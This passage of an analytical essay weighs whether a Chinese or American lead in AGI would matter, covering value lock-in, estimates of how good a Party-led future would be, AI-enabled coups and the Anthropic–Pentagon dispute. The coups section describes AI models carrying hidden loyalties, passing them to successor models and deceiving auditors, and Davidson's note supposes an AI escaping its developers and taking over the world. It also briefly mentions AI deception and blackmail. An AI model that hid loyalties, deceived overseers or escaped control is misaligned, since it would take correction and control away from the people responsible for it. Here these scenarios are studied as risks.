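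These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If the same engineers trained every system, one hidden flaw could affect them all. Comparing copies also would not correct a mistake in the original, so if the engineers had misunderstood what the Party leadership meant by "stability", the institution would preserve the misunderstanding.

Lock-in therefore requires much better alignment than the Hangzhou case did. In that case, the AI only had to carry out the leaders' orders, and they could correct it when it misunderstood them. To lock in their values, it would have to keep interpreting their wishes correctly after they are gone, in circumstances they couldn't foresee. A cautious ruler would want to keep the power to amend the AI's instructions, but a later leader who inherited that power could use it to liberalise the country. If the ruler gave up the power, he would have to trust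 the first version completely.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued that AI could make this the most important century, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. The paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplies much of the missing analysis. But it addresses what technology would allow, and a government able to build such an institution might never do so.

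William MacAskill, a philosopher now at Forethought, gave a historical parallel in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Before 221 BC, Confucians, Legalists, Mohists and other schools competed for influence over China's warring states. The Qin emperor unified the country and suppressed Legalism's rivals. His dynasty soon fell, but the Han rulers who followed eventually adopted Confucianism, which remained the main official philosophy, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century. The example shows that one victory can shape a country's values for two thousand years without any AI, although Confucianism did lose its official position when foreign powers and new ideas arrived.

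In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that events this century other than human extinction could have effects that last indefinitely. He lists ways people could lock in the future, including leaders who don't age and the deliberate design of the minds that come after them. He addresses how long the effects of a decision could last, but doesn't show that Beijing would be the one to make it.

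### Whose values would last

The Party's values have changed repeatedly, which casts doubt on the idea that AGI would preserve its present ones. The Party was founded in 1921 as a revolutionary Marxist party. It collectivised the farms in the 1950s, gave them back to households after Mao died and began admitting private business owners in the early 2000s. If it had locked in its values in 1966, China would still be in the Cultural Revolution. Anyone who predicted the country's future from Party doctrine that year would have been badly wrong, and there is no reason to think the doctrine of 2026 is final.

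However, AI could stop such change. Deng could reverse Mao's policies because Mao was dead and enough officials agreed with Deng. An AI system that screened every candidate for office, or rejected orders that contradicted its founding instructions, would have given Deng no chance to do so. This history is then a reason to worry about when such AI arrives, because the values that lasted would be those of whoever was in charge at the time.

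Xi raised this danger in a January 2013 speech to officials, which the Party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019. He said that one important reason for the Soviet collapse was the complete repudiation of the country's history, including Lenin and Stalin. Caplan explains the collapse similarly but considers it good luck, while Xi treats it as a warning.

A leader who wants continuity won't necessarily do everything possible to get it. Mao purged Deng twice but never had him killed, and he brought him back between the purges. Caplan uses this to argue that the Communists could have tried much harder to make their system last. AI would make trying easier, since a leader could keep a colleague he distrusted out of power without killing him. But other senior officials would have to accept a system that might one day exclude them too, and a leader who had changed his own mind in office might hesitate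 to stop his successors from changing theirs.

The Party might more plausibly lock in its rule than its beliefs. Its monopoly on power is the one principle it has kept since 1949, while its economic policy has gone from collective farms to stock exchanges. An AI ordered to protect that monopoly and otherwise obey whoever led the Party at the time would leave later leaders free to be kinder or crueller. This would be terrible for anyone who wanted elections, but far less final than the fixed goals that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

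A participant in the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argued that chance in inheritance and choice of mates almost always disrupts plans for permanent rule within a few generations, and asked for a plausible account of one lasting more than a hundred generations. Another replied that a world government might genetically engineer people to be docile. The first participant's objection is a good one against a hereditary dynasty, but it has less force against an institution that runs on software, which doesn't depend on biological inheritance.

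### One world state or several armed blocs

Permanent rule over the world would be much harder for the Party to achieve than permanent rule over China. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. The Party already controls a great power, so it has done part of the first task, and outside competition is the main remaining obstacle.

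Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he called such an outcome "probably more likely than most people think". These numbers are guesses and aren't specific to China or AGI, but the gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent shows how much his estimate depended on the survival of rival states.

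Caplan also considered the route that advocates of racing fear most, in which a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest. Bostrom had suggested this possibility in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006). Caplan answered that modern communications made it very unlikely that the leader could keep a monopoly on the technology for long enough. Chinese laboratories were only several months behind American ones in 2026, which supports him so far. AI that rapidly improved itself could still prove him wrong by giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

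Amodei points out that rival blocs could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. Autocracy might therefore become permanent without a world state. He compares the danger to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three totalitarian powers divide the world and wage endless war.

Caplan had already argued that Orwell's arrangement would be stable. Officials in one bloc would see only misery in the others, so foreign travel wouldn't make them doubt their own system. Having permanent enemies would keep them enthusiastic, and each bloc would only have to keep pace with other stagnant ones. The main threat to the arrangement would be secession, because a new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

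In Amodei's future, unlike Orwell's, at least one of the blocs would probably be a democracy. Chinese officials could then still compare their own country with a free one, and similar comparisons with the West did much to undermine Soviet rule. But AGI could weaken this effect. If obedient AI made China rich, the contrast would be smaller, and the machines that enforced the Party's orders would not become disillusioned by seeing life abroad, as human officials might.

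Whether several blocs could last indefinitely depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If nuclear deterrence survives, or if AI makes borders easier to defend, each government might be safe from the others for a long time. If attack becomes easier, the blocs would probably arm and fight until one had won or they agreed to limits. Competition would also restrict what a bloc could lock in. A government that banned all change would fall behind one that kept improving its weapons and factories, so a bloc that wanted to keep its aims fixed would have to let its methods change, and AI might be good at managing that.

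So the Party might be able to keep ruling China for centuries without ever leading in AI. For its rule to last millions of years, as in the paper by Finnveden and his co-authors, no rival could ever become able to end it. An American lead would help prevent a Chinese world state, but it would do much less to prevent permanent rule inside China unless the United States used its lead to force changes there. Amodei hopes for something similar. He wants a coalition of democracies strong enough to "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and an international taboo under which large-scale AI surveillance might count as a crime against humanity.

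### A mechanism open to any ruler

None of the four steps is specific to China or communism. An institution could store a liberal constitution or the wishes of a company's founder in the same way. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, through gradual unions like the European one, but thought it might then decay into tyranny with no free country left to compare it with. He also feared movements that demand great sacrifices to avert a disaster, and gave "Green totalitarianism" as an example. *AI-Enabled Coups* applies to elected presidents as much as to general secretaries. Amodei worries about democracies in which a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

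China differs from the United States mainly in that the Party already faces few barriers to permanent rule. It doesn't face contested elections or independent courts, and the army answers to the Party, not the state. An American leader who wanted permanent power would have to overcome voters, judges and fifty state governments, which would take time and alert people to the danger. Lock-in is therefore more likely if the Party gets AGI, but how much more likely depends on how well American institutions would hold up.

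Caplan's remedy for permanent tyranny was to preserve many independent governments, so that people could compare them and leave the bad ones. This is a reason to oppose Chinese domination of the world, and also to be wary of any American lead large enough to deprive other countries of real independence.

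## How good or bad a safe Party-led future would be

Even people who expect the Party to fall one day need to consider how good life under it would be. Premise 6 involves weighing an American lead against some extra risk of catastrophe, which requires a scale that includes both.

On one such scale, a safe US-led future has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0. The relative value, *v*, is the value of a safe Party-led future on that scale. Someone who puts *v* at 0.8 would be equally content with a safe Party-led future and with a gamble that offered an 80 per cent chance of a safe US-led future and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

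If *v* is close to 1, avoiding catastrophe matters far more than which country leads. If it is close to 0, a safe Party-led future is almost as bad as a catastrophe, and a person might accept a large risk of catastrophe to prevent it. If it is below 0, the Party keeping control of AI would be worse than everyone losing control of it. That view is extreme but consistent for someone who expects a Party-led future to contain more suffering than good. A person who prefers Party leadership has a *v* above 1.

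Opinions about America and about catastrophe also affect *v*. Someone who expects an American government to abuse AGI badly will put *v* higher without thinking any better of the Party. Someone who thinks people could live tolerably under an AI they didn't control will put *v* lower, because catastrophe then looks less bad.

How good or bad this future seems also depends heavily on whether a person counts the welfare of people alive today, their rights, or the far larger populations that might live later.

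### People alive today

OscarD, who works on international AI governance, tried to answer this question in an October 2025 essay. He isn't American, but he has more American than Chinese friends, and he wanted to know whether his support for the United States was merely selfish. He takes a fairly utilitarian view, judging a future by how well the lives in it go.

He tentatively expects the average person in a Party-led future to have a fairly good life, because a secure Party might repress people less and superintelligence could run a planned economy competently. His argument about minorities is harder to accept, because it gives persecution less weight the more completely the persecution succeeds. He calls the persecution deeply tragic but expects it to weigh little in the total, since almost everyone in a much larger future population would be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the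 Party might have brutally assimilated everyone else.

Some people think ordinary citizens would do better if the Party controlled AGI than if American companies did. Joseph Chu, replying to OscarD, pointed out that the Party is still nominally communist and might share out the wealth AGI created. He feared that in the United States the heads of AI companies would own everything, and everyone else would live on a basic income that the owners could withdraw. He admitted that the Party might keep the wealth for itself. Another supporter, in the online discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, called fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than free speech.

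Xi's record on sharing wealth is mixed. One participant in that discussion credited him with a campaign against inequality, but noted that Xi opposes generous public healthcare and pensions, which he calls "welfarism". In downturns his government has tended to invest in strategic industries instead of helping households spend. OscarD thought the Party would probably still provide for its people, but he worried that a state has less reason to look after citizens who are no longer economically useful and cannot vote. Xu found that welfare spending grew more slowly in Chinese counties with better surveillance, which gives that worry some support.

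The person who started the discussion, like about four in five people alive today, was a citizen of neither country, and asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each. One person replied that Americans argue over whether to put America first, whereas people they had met in China were usually confused about what other policy there could be. That impression comes from a limited number of conversations, but the question is a good one. Chinese citizens might share in the Party's wealth while Indonesians or Nigerians got very little, and a US-led future might treat foreigners no better.

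Happiness surveys offer a rough check on life under the Party today. A commenter replying to OscarD collected figures from the World Happiness Report, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scores 5.921 and ranks 68th of 147 countries, while Taiwan scores 6.669, South Korea 6.038 and Indonesia 5.617. Chu replied that China ranked first in a 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos. Another commenter explained that Ipsos recruits only online and so misses much of the poorer half of the population, while the World Happiness Report interviews people by phone and in person. Chu accepted this and revised his view of the Party's record.

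If a score of 0 were as bad as death, and Taiwan showed what China would be like as a democracy, the ratio of the two scores would put *v* at about 0.89. This estimate is crude. Taiwan is richer than China, which probably explains part of the gap, and some people in China may not tell an interviewer what they think. The Uyghurs' experience also barely affects the average, because they are a small share of the population. More importantly, the scores reflect life under a Party without AGI. Even so, anyone who counts only the welfare of people alive today would have to expect life under the Party to get much worse to put *v* near 0.

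### Whether the winner matters after superintelligence

Scott Alexander thinks the difference might almost disappear. His Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written while Joe Biden was president, considers a "singularity" in which AI compresses thousands of years of progress into a few years and remains aligned. Whoever controlled the AI would have so much to give away that disputes over how to divide it would matter little.

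On this view the ruler only has to be decent enough not to ruin the future, to take sensible advice from the AI and to let people enjoy what it makes. Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the ruler being "not actively a sadist", but he thinks Xi, Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that condition. Alexander would let China's National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter settle the remaining disputes. He doesn't think switching from one to another is worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival, so his *v* is close to 1.

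Abundance would settle some disputes better than others. Alexander says the remaining questions would include when people may have children and how far they may alter their own minds. The Chinese government limited many couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015, and wealth would not have made that policy harmless to a couple who wanted two. Alexander also attributes the camps in Xinjiang to the Party's fear of revolt, but leaves out its wish to change what the detainees believed.

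In a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander writes that the more important people think AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier indifference, because AI would matter most in a singularity. He mainly argues in the later essay that safety measures would shorten the US lead too little to matter.

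### Rights and consent

OscarD concedes that a Party-led future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake. People under Party rule might be healthy, rich and content but have no say in who governs them, and to someone with those values, their welfare would not make up for that.

One participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* criticized the Party because the idea that rulers need the permission of the ruled is foreign to its whole system. The Party took power by force, formally rejects elections and blocks its citizens from reading Wikipedia. In the participant's view, Americans had often failed to live up to their own ideals but had written them down, so later generations could appeal to them. An AI trained on American writing would learn about those ideals too.

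This is a strong reason to put *v* below 1. It would bring *v* close to 0 only if a life without political rights were barely better than no life at all, and most of the 1.4 billion people who live under the Party would presumably reject that. A belief in rights also makes it harder to justify risking a catastrophe to avoid Party rule. A catastrophe could end the rights of everyone alive, and a government that raised the risk of one to stay ahead of China would impose that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. So someone who takes consent seriously might detest the Party and still refuse to risk other people's lives to avoid its rule.

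### The people who might come later

If people settle other star systems, or create minds that run on computers, nearly everyone who ever lives may live in the future. OscarD gives most weight to these populations, and they are his main reason for preferring the United States. He thinks a Party-led future could be pretty good but would probably miss most of the value humanity could achieve.

OscarD starts from the idea that the best possible future would be very different from today's world, and that nobody yet knows what it would look like. People would have to discover it through moral argument, as they have gradually come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He has the impression that most of this progress began in the West, though he notes that the Soviet Union was arguably ahead on women's employment. He expects one or a few leaders to hold nearly all power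 in a Party-led future, and doubts that they would take strange new ideas as seriously as a liberal society would. He thinks that moral truths, if they exist, probably don't resemble any current ideology, and that even if they don't exist, a process open to many views would lead to a future that more people could endorse.

He blames the political system for this, not Chinese culture. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's heritage, and he rates it far higher for openness and for moral and institutional innovation.

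Althaus and Harris (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, describe another advantage of having many views, which is that people with different ideals can bargain. In an example they borrow from MacAskill and a co-author, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and the two agree to build a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Under a single ruler, nobody else has the power to strike such a bargain.

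*v* depends on whether a US-led future would reach the best outcome, and none of this shows that it would. Suppose an excellent future is worth a thousand times as much as a pretty good one, and a US-led world has a 10 per cent chance of reaching it. If a Party-led world has a 5 per cent chance, *v* is about 0.5. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance, *v* is about 0.02. Ordinary people's lives in the pretty good future are the same in both cases. Someone can therefore agree with OscarD that most people under the Party would live well and still put *v* almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

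The replies to OscarD mostly suggest that he overestimates the gap. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubts that the West would stay pluralist. He expects the most efficient economy after AGI to consist of copies of one central AI, or systems that share its values, because they would waste nothing on conflicting incentives. If he is right, the variety of views that OscarD values might fade whichever country led.

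OscarD had claimed that China is weaker in moral philosophy, and had written that the schools he agrees with, such as utilitarianism, are more prominent in the West. Another commenter asked how he had taken Eastern philosophy into account. He replied that his claim was an impression and that he finds Western analytic philosophy more useful. He had thought of citing university rankings but didn't know how far to trust them. The prominence of the schools he agrees with is a poor measure of which society is better at finding moral truth, since it assumes that those schools are at least partly right.

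Chu pointed to Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and stressed equal concern for everyone more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. But the Qin emperor suppressed Mohism, along with other schools. This history supports OscarD's view more than Chu's, because a Chinese society produced the kind of moral idea Chu admires and then lost it under centralised rule.

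OscarD also cites two weak comparisons. In a ranking of 24 large countries by charitable giving, China came last at 0.03 per cent of GDP, against 1.44 per cent for the United States. He puts little weight on this, and Chu explained that scandals have damaged trust in Chinese charities and that many people expect families or the government to do this work. OscarD also thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, but he agreed with a commenter that it was plausible that China's efficiency-minded government might switch to meat substitutes sooner than the United States, where they could become a partisan issue.

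The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the essay had missed the most important question. He thinks people should assume that AI will concentrate power anyway. National culture would then matter less than what the few people in charge want, especially how they prefer to work out what to do and whether they would use AI to become wiser. OscarD answered that superhuman advice would probably matter more than any improvement in the leaders themselves.

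An AI's advice would help only if the leader wanted it. Althaus and Harris argue that an AI that served a fanatic's deepest wishes might not correct his beliefs, since he may most want to see them confirmed. But they describe today's Party as a pragmatic technocracy that long ago gave up Mao's fanaticism, and guess that between 5 and 25 per cent of its members are true believers. A pragmatic leader might well listen to an AI that told him his policies were making people miserable, but he might be less willing to listen if it told him to give up power.

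OscarD is fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better. He calls each of his arguments fairly fuzzy and claims no particular expertise on China. He also expects a Chinese lead to make misaligned AI more likely, partly because the lead would probably be so narrow that both countries would race recklessly. He finds the effect on the risk of war too unclear to judge. Those two points don't affect *v*, which assumes that the AI is safe.

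### Futures worse than catastrophe

*v* is below 0 only if a safe Party-led future would be worse than losing control of AI. Poverty and censorship would hardly be enough to make it that bad. People who think it could be usually point to deliberate cruelty, because a ruler with an obedient superintelligence could make his enemies suffer on an enormous scale for as long as he liked.

Wei Dai thinks this danger may be greater in the West. He told OscarD that he was torn, and "may actually slightly prefer" a Party-dominated future, despite his family's history with the Party. One reason is that many more people in the West believe that certain acts, and even thoughts, deserve eternal divine punishment. Another is that Western groups might break away into self-sufficient colonies with vast computing power and make their own rules. He considers both futures incredibly risky. Another commenter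 added that US-led outcomes seem likely to vary more, so the very worst outcomes might be more likely there. Greater variation would also make the very best outcomes more likely, so it favors a Party-led future only for someone who cares more about avoiding the worst.

Althaus and Harris surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about punishment. They asked whether respondents agreed that, if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted a respondent as seriously endorsing this only if that person agreed, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

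Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, so belief in God doesn't seem to explain these answers. Althaus raised the results with Wei Dai as a reason to worry more about a China-led future.

These figures come from 1,084 people, about a third of the original sample. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or gave figures that were far from adding up. Wei Dai found a table in the supplementary material in which a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain, a result he thought so crazy that something must have gone wrong. Althaus explained that the table included almost everyone,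 attentive or not, and that after the exclusions the top quarter of Chinese respondents answered 10 per cent or more. Wei Dai replied that such a large drop suggested Chinese participants had answered less carefully than American and British ones, so even the filtered Chinese answers might be noisier.

Harris answered that they had designed the three conditions so that people clicking at random would rarely meet them all, and that the headline result held up when she put back everyone who had been excluded. She is right about random clicking, since someone answering at random would agree with the statement three times in seven and pick "forever" one time in eleven, so only about 4 per cent of random answers would qualify. But "forever" was the last option, so someone who always chose the last answer would qualify every time.

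The survey therefore gives a fairly good reason to doubt that Americans are more inclined than Chinese people to build a hell, and a weaker reason to think Chinese people are more inclined to do so. The samples came from online panels that don't represent whole populations, translation may have changed the questions, and answers to such abstract questions are a poor guide to what people would do. The respondents also won't control an AGI, and nobody has put these questions to the Party's leaders.

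In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether a world takeover by one person or a small group would be worse than one by an AI. He begins by comparing an ordinary person with an ordinary AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than society watches people.

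But most people and most AI systems wouldn't try to take over the world, so Davidson compares the ones that would. An AI that took over must have escaped its developers' control, which suggests their methods had failed. They might still have given it decent values, even if they hadn't made it defer to people. A person who took over would be more likely than most to be narcissistic or psychopathic, and people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson thinks an AI would be less likely to do. A human ruler who had already won would have less reason to mistreat anyone, but might still make disastrous mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

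He calls this a rough research note and raises a good objection himself. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness, and an AI that took over with those drives might make a world with little value to people. His confidence that AI is nice also dates from early 2025, and Amodei has since described deception and blackmail by AI models, which count against it.

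If Davidson is right and one man came to rule the world through the Party, *v* could be below 0. But Davidson describes someone who sets out to seize power. A general secretary whose laboratories finished first might gain world power without having sought it, so he need not be as ruthless. Davidson's argument would apply equally to an American who took such power, so a US-led future belongs at the top of the scale only if American institutions can prevent that.

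## Whether US-led AI would stay under democratic control

If the United States won the race to AGI, control of it might end up in any of several places. A president could control an obedient AGI through the armed forces and federal agencies. Control could instead be divided under the constitutional system, with Congress limiting the AGI's use, courts enforcing the limits and voters able to remove whoever was in charge. The company that built it could keep control, or an alliance of democracies could share it.

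Premise 4, that US-led AI would be substantially better, is most convincing if the constitutional system controls it. Aschenbrenner defended democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. Nobody could easily correct a president with an obedient army, or a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him. An alliance would add foreign governments as a further check and give some people outside America a say in AI that would affect them.

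A private company would probably control the AGI at first, because private companies are building it. Some critics of the Party would rather risk control by the heads of American laboratories. But Washington is unlikely to leave a decisive weapon with a company, just as it would not have let one own the first atomic bomb. If the government took over, the executive branch would be best placed to run the system, since it commands the military, signs the contracts and decides what is secret. Control by an alliance looks least likely, because the United States would have to give up some control of its most valuable technology. Bessent's warning against letting any other nation set the global standard suggests it would be reluctant to do so.

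If the United States led in AI, Congress and the courts would still have to establish constitutional control, perhaps quickly, over a system that most of their members had never seen.

### Coups without accomplices

A general needs soldiers to overthrow a government, and a president needs officials to defy the courts. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this protection. If machines that obeyed one person filled those jobs, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. The machines wouldn't have to fill every job, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop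 other forces from intervening.

Military robots might be openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, since the head of state commands the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want the robots to obey.

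AI systems might also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AI and tell it to build a hidden loyalty to himself into the next model, which would build the same loyalty into its successor. A later model in this line might eventually run military equipment. Developers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. It might become much harder to discover if one company's AI were far better than anything its auditors had.

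A few people might keep the most capable system to themselves. Executives could claim they need unrestricted access for their work, and officials could cite national security. They could then use the system to hack into military robots, design weapons or plan a political campaign.

An elected leader could also take power gradually, by removing checks on his office while mostly staying within the law, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With enough AI investigators, a president could pursue his opponents for offences that nearly everyone else gets away with. He could also replace obstructive civil servants, including those who run elections. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, he would have less reason to care whether ordinary citizens prospered, a problem already familiar in countries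 that depend on oil revenue.

Forethought's scenarios for a seizure of power all require AI far more capable than today's, and many also require armies or governments to have adopted it widely. The scenarios describe how a seizure could happen but can't establish how likely it is. Forethought expects military competition to be a main reason for deploying autonomous systems before safeguards are ready. It also warns that a single government project, which some Americans want in order to beat China, would give very few people control of the best AI. Racing might therefore help the United States win while making the American future worse.

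If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, whoever seized the American government in a coup would inherit that advantage over other countries. Seeking a lead that large therefore calls for more confidence in American institutions than only trying to keep pace with China.

### Amodei's limits on democracies

Amodei ranks democracies second only to the Party among the actors he fears, partly because AI takes so few people to operate. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and intelligence agencies from turning on their own people, but he thinks AI might let a government get around them. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares well-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

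Amodei's proposed ban on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda follows from his general rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Existing law may not be enough to prevent such surveillance. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings would have been difficult before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

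Autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice are harder cases because democracies have legitimate uses for them. He wants caution with both, and possibly direct oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He ranks companies lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Still, he suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use vast computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

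Most of this depends on legislators acting before the technology arrives, and a president who believes he is in a race can object that each limit helps China. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had instead written two of its limits into its contracts, and in February 2026 the government demanded that it remove them.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei refused to let the department use Anthropic's Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He supported most other military work, and said the department already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

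He objected to mass domestic surveillance in principle. He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current AI isn't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted his offer to work together on their reliability.

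The Department of War wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree or lose its contract, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei said officials had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

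On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, he said he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The government had a better argument than Trump's insult suggests. Voters elect the president and Congress, and nobody elected Amodei. A commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse halfway through, and the Pentagon feared that such a refusal could cost lives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,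 but argued that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the dispute was mostly about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

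Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected any government mission. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said the exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. But according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited one case in court in which Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers, and another in which Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The second case is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

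Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. On 27 August, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

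A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority decided that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe. The majority did not dispute the California court's view that Anthropic had no malicious intent.

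Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is evidence both for and against premise 4. An American company refused the president's demand, published its reasons and won a ruling against his government. When Beijing stopped the sale of Manus, it published one line and kept two of the company's leaders in the country. But the president tried to ruin an American company's business with the military, and one court found that he did so partly to punish its speech. Anthropic's refusal also limited only its own product. The Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and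 it announced a new deal with OpenAI at almost the same time as it broke with Anthropic.

Forethought had recommended writing limits into government contracts partly because a government can't change a contract on its own. Hegseth didn't need to change this contract, because he could exclude the supplier. Forethought also wants military AI that sometimes refuses an order even when a commander insists the order is legal. In theory, a contract for "any lawful use" allows such refusals. But someone attempting a coup would call his orders lawful, and a department that treats possible refusals as a supply chain risk has reason to buy models that don't refuse.

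Anthropic's limits would also do little for people outside the United States. The surveillance exception covers only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence. Advocates of an American lead usually say it would be better for the whole world, so foreigners can reasonably ask what would protect them from American surveillance.

### The case that a Chinese win would not be much worse

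Some people who accept that the Party is repressive still doubt that an American win would be much better. They think advocates of racing must show that Washington uses AI with more restraint, and they see little evidence that it does. The American government already uses AI in war and in cyber operations, and it has punished a company for setting limits. It has also imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and it could automate sanctions to shut anyone whose opinions it disliked out of the financial system.

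The same critics doubt that the wealth AGI created would be widely shared among Americans. The United States has been the world's largest economy for decades and remains very unequal, so they expect AI to help a small group of owners lock in their position. They might still prefer an American oligarchy to a Chinese one, but not strongly enough to justify a dangerous race.

People far from both countries have a further reason for doubt, because they are more likely to have experienced American military force than Chinese. The United States has more than 700 military bases abroad, while China has one, in Djibouti. China also imprisons people at about a fifth of the American rate.

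These comparisons favour China less than they seem to. Imprisonment rates don't measure censorship or China's restrictions on where its citizens may live. A country that can't send large forces overseas will fight mostly near home. China fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and later against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, though it has not fought a war since 1979. This restraint may reflect its aims, its weaker navy or both, and AGI could strengthen its navy without changing its aims.

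A Gallup poll found that more people worldwide disapproved than approved of the United States, and the same was true of China. Neither would therefore be a popular winner of a race to AGI, but someone can disapprove of both and still much prefer one. Approval of a country today is also a poor measure of whether people would trust its government with an AGI that obeyed it.

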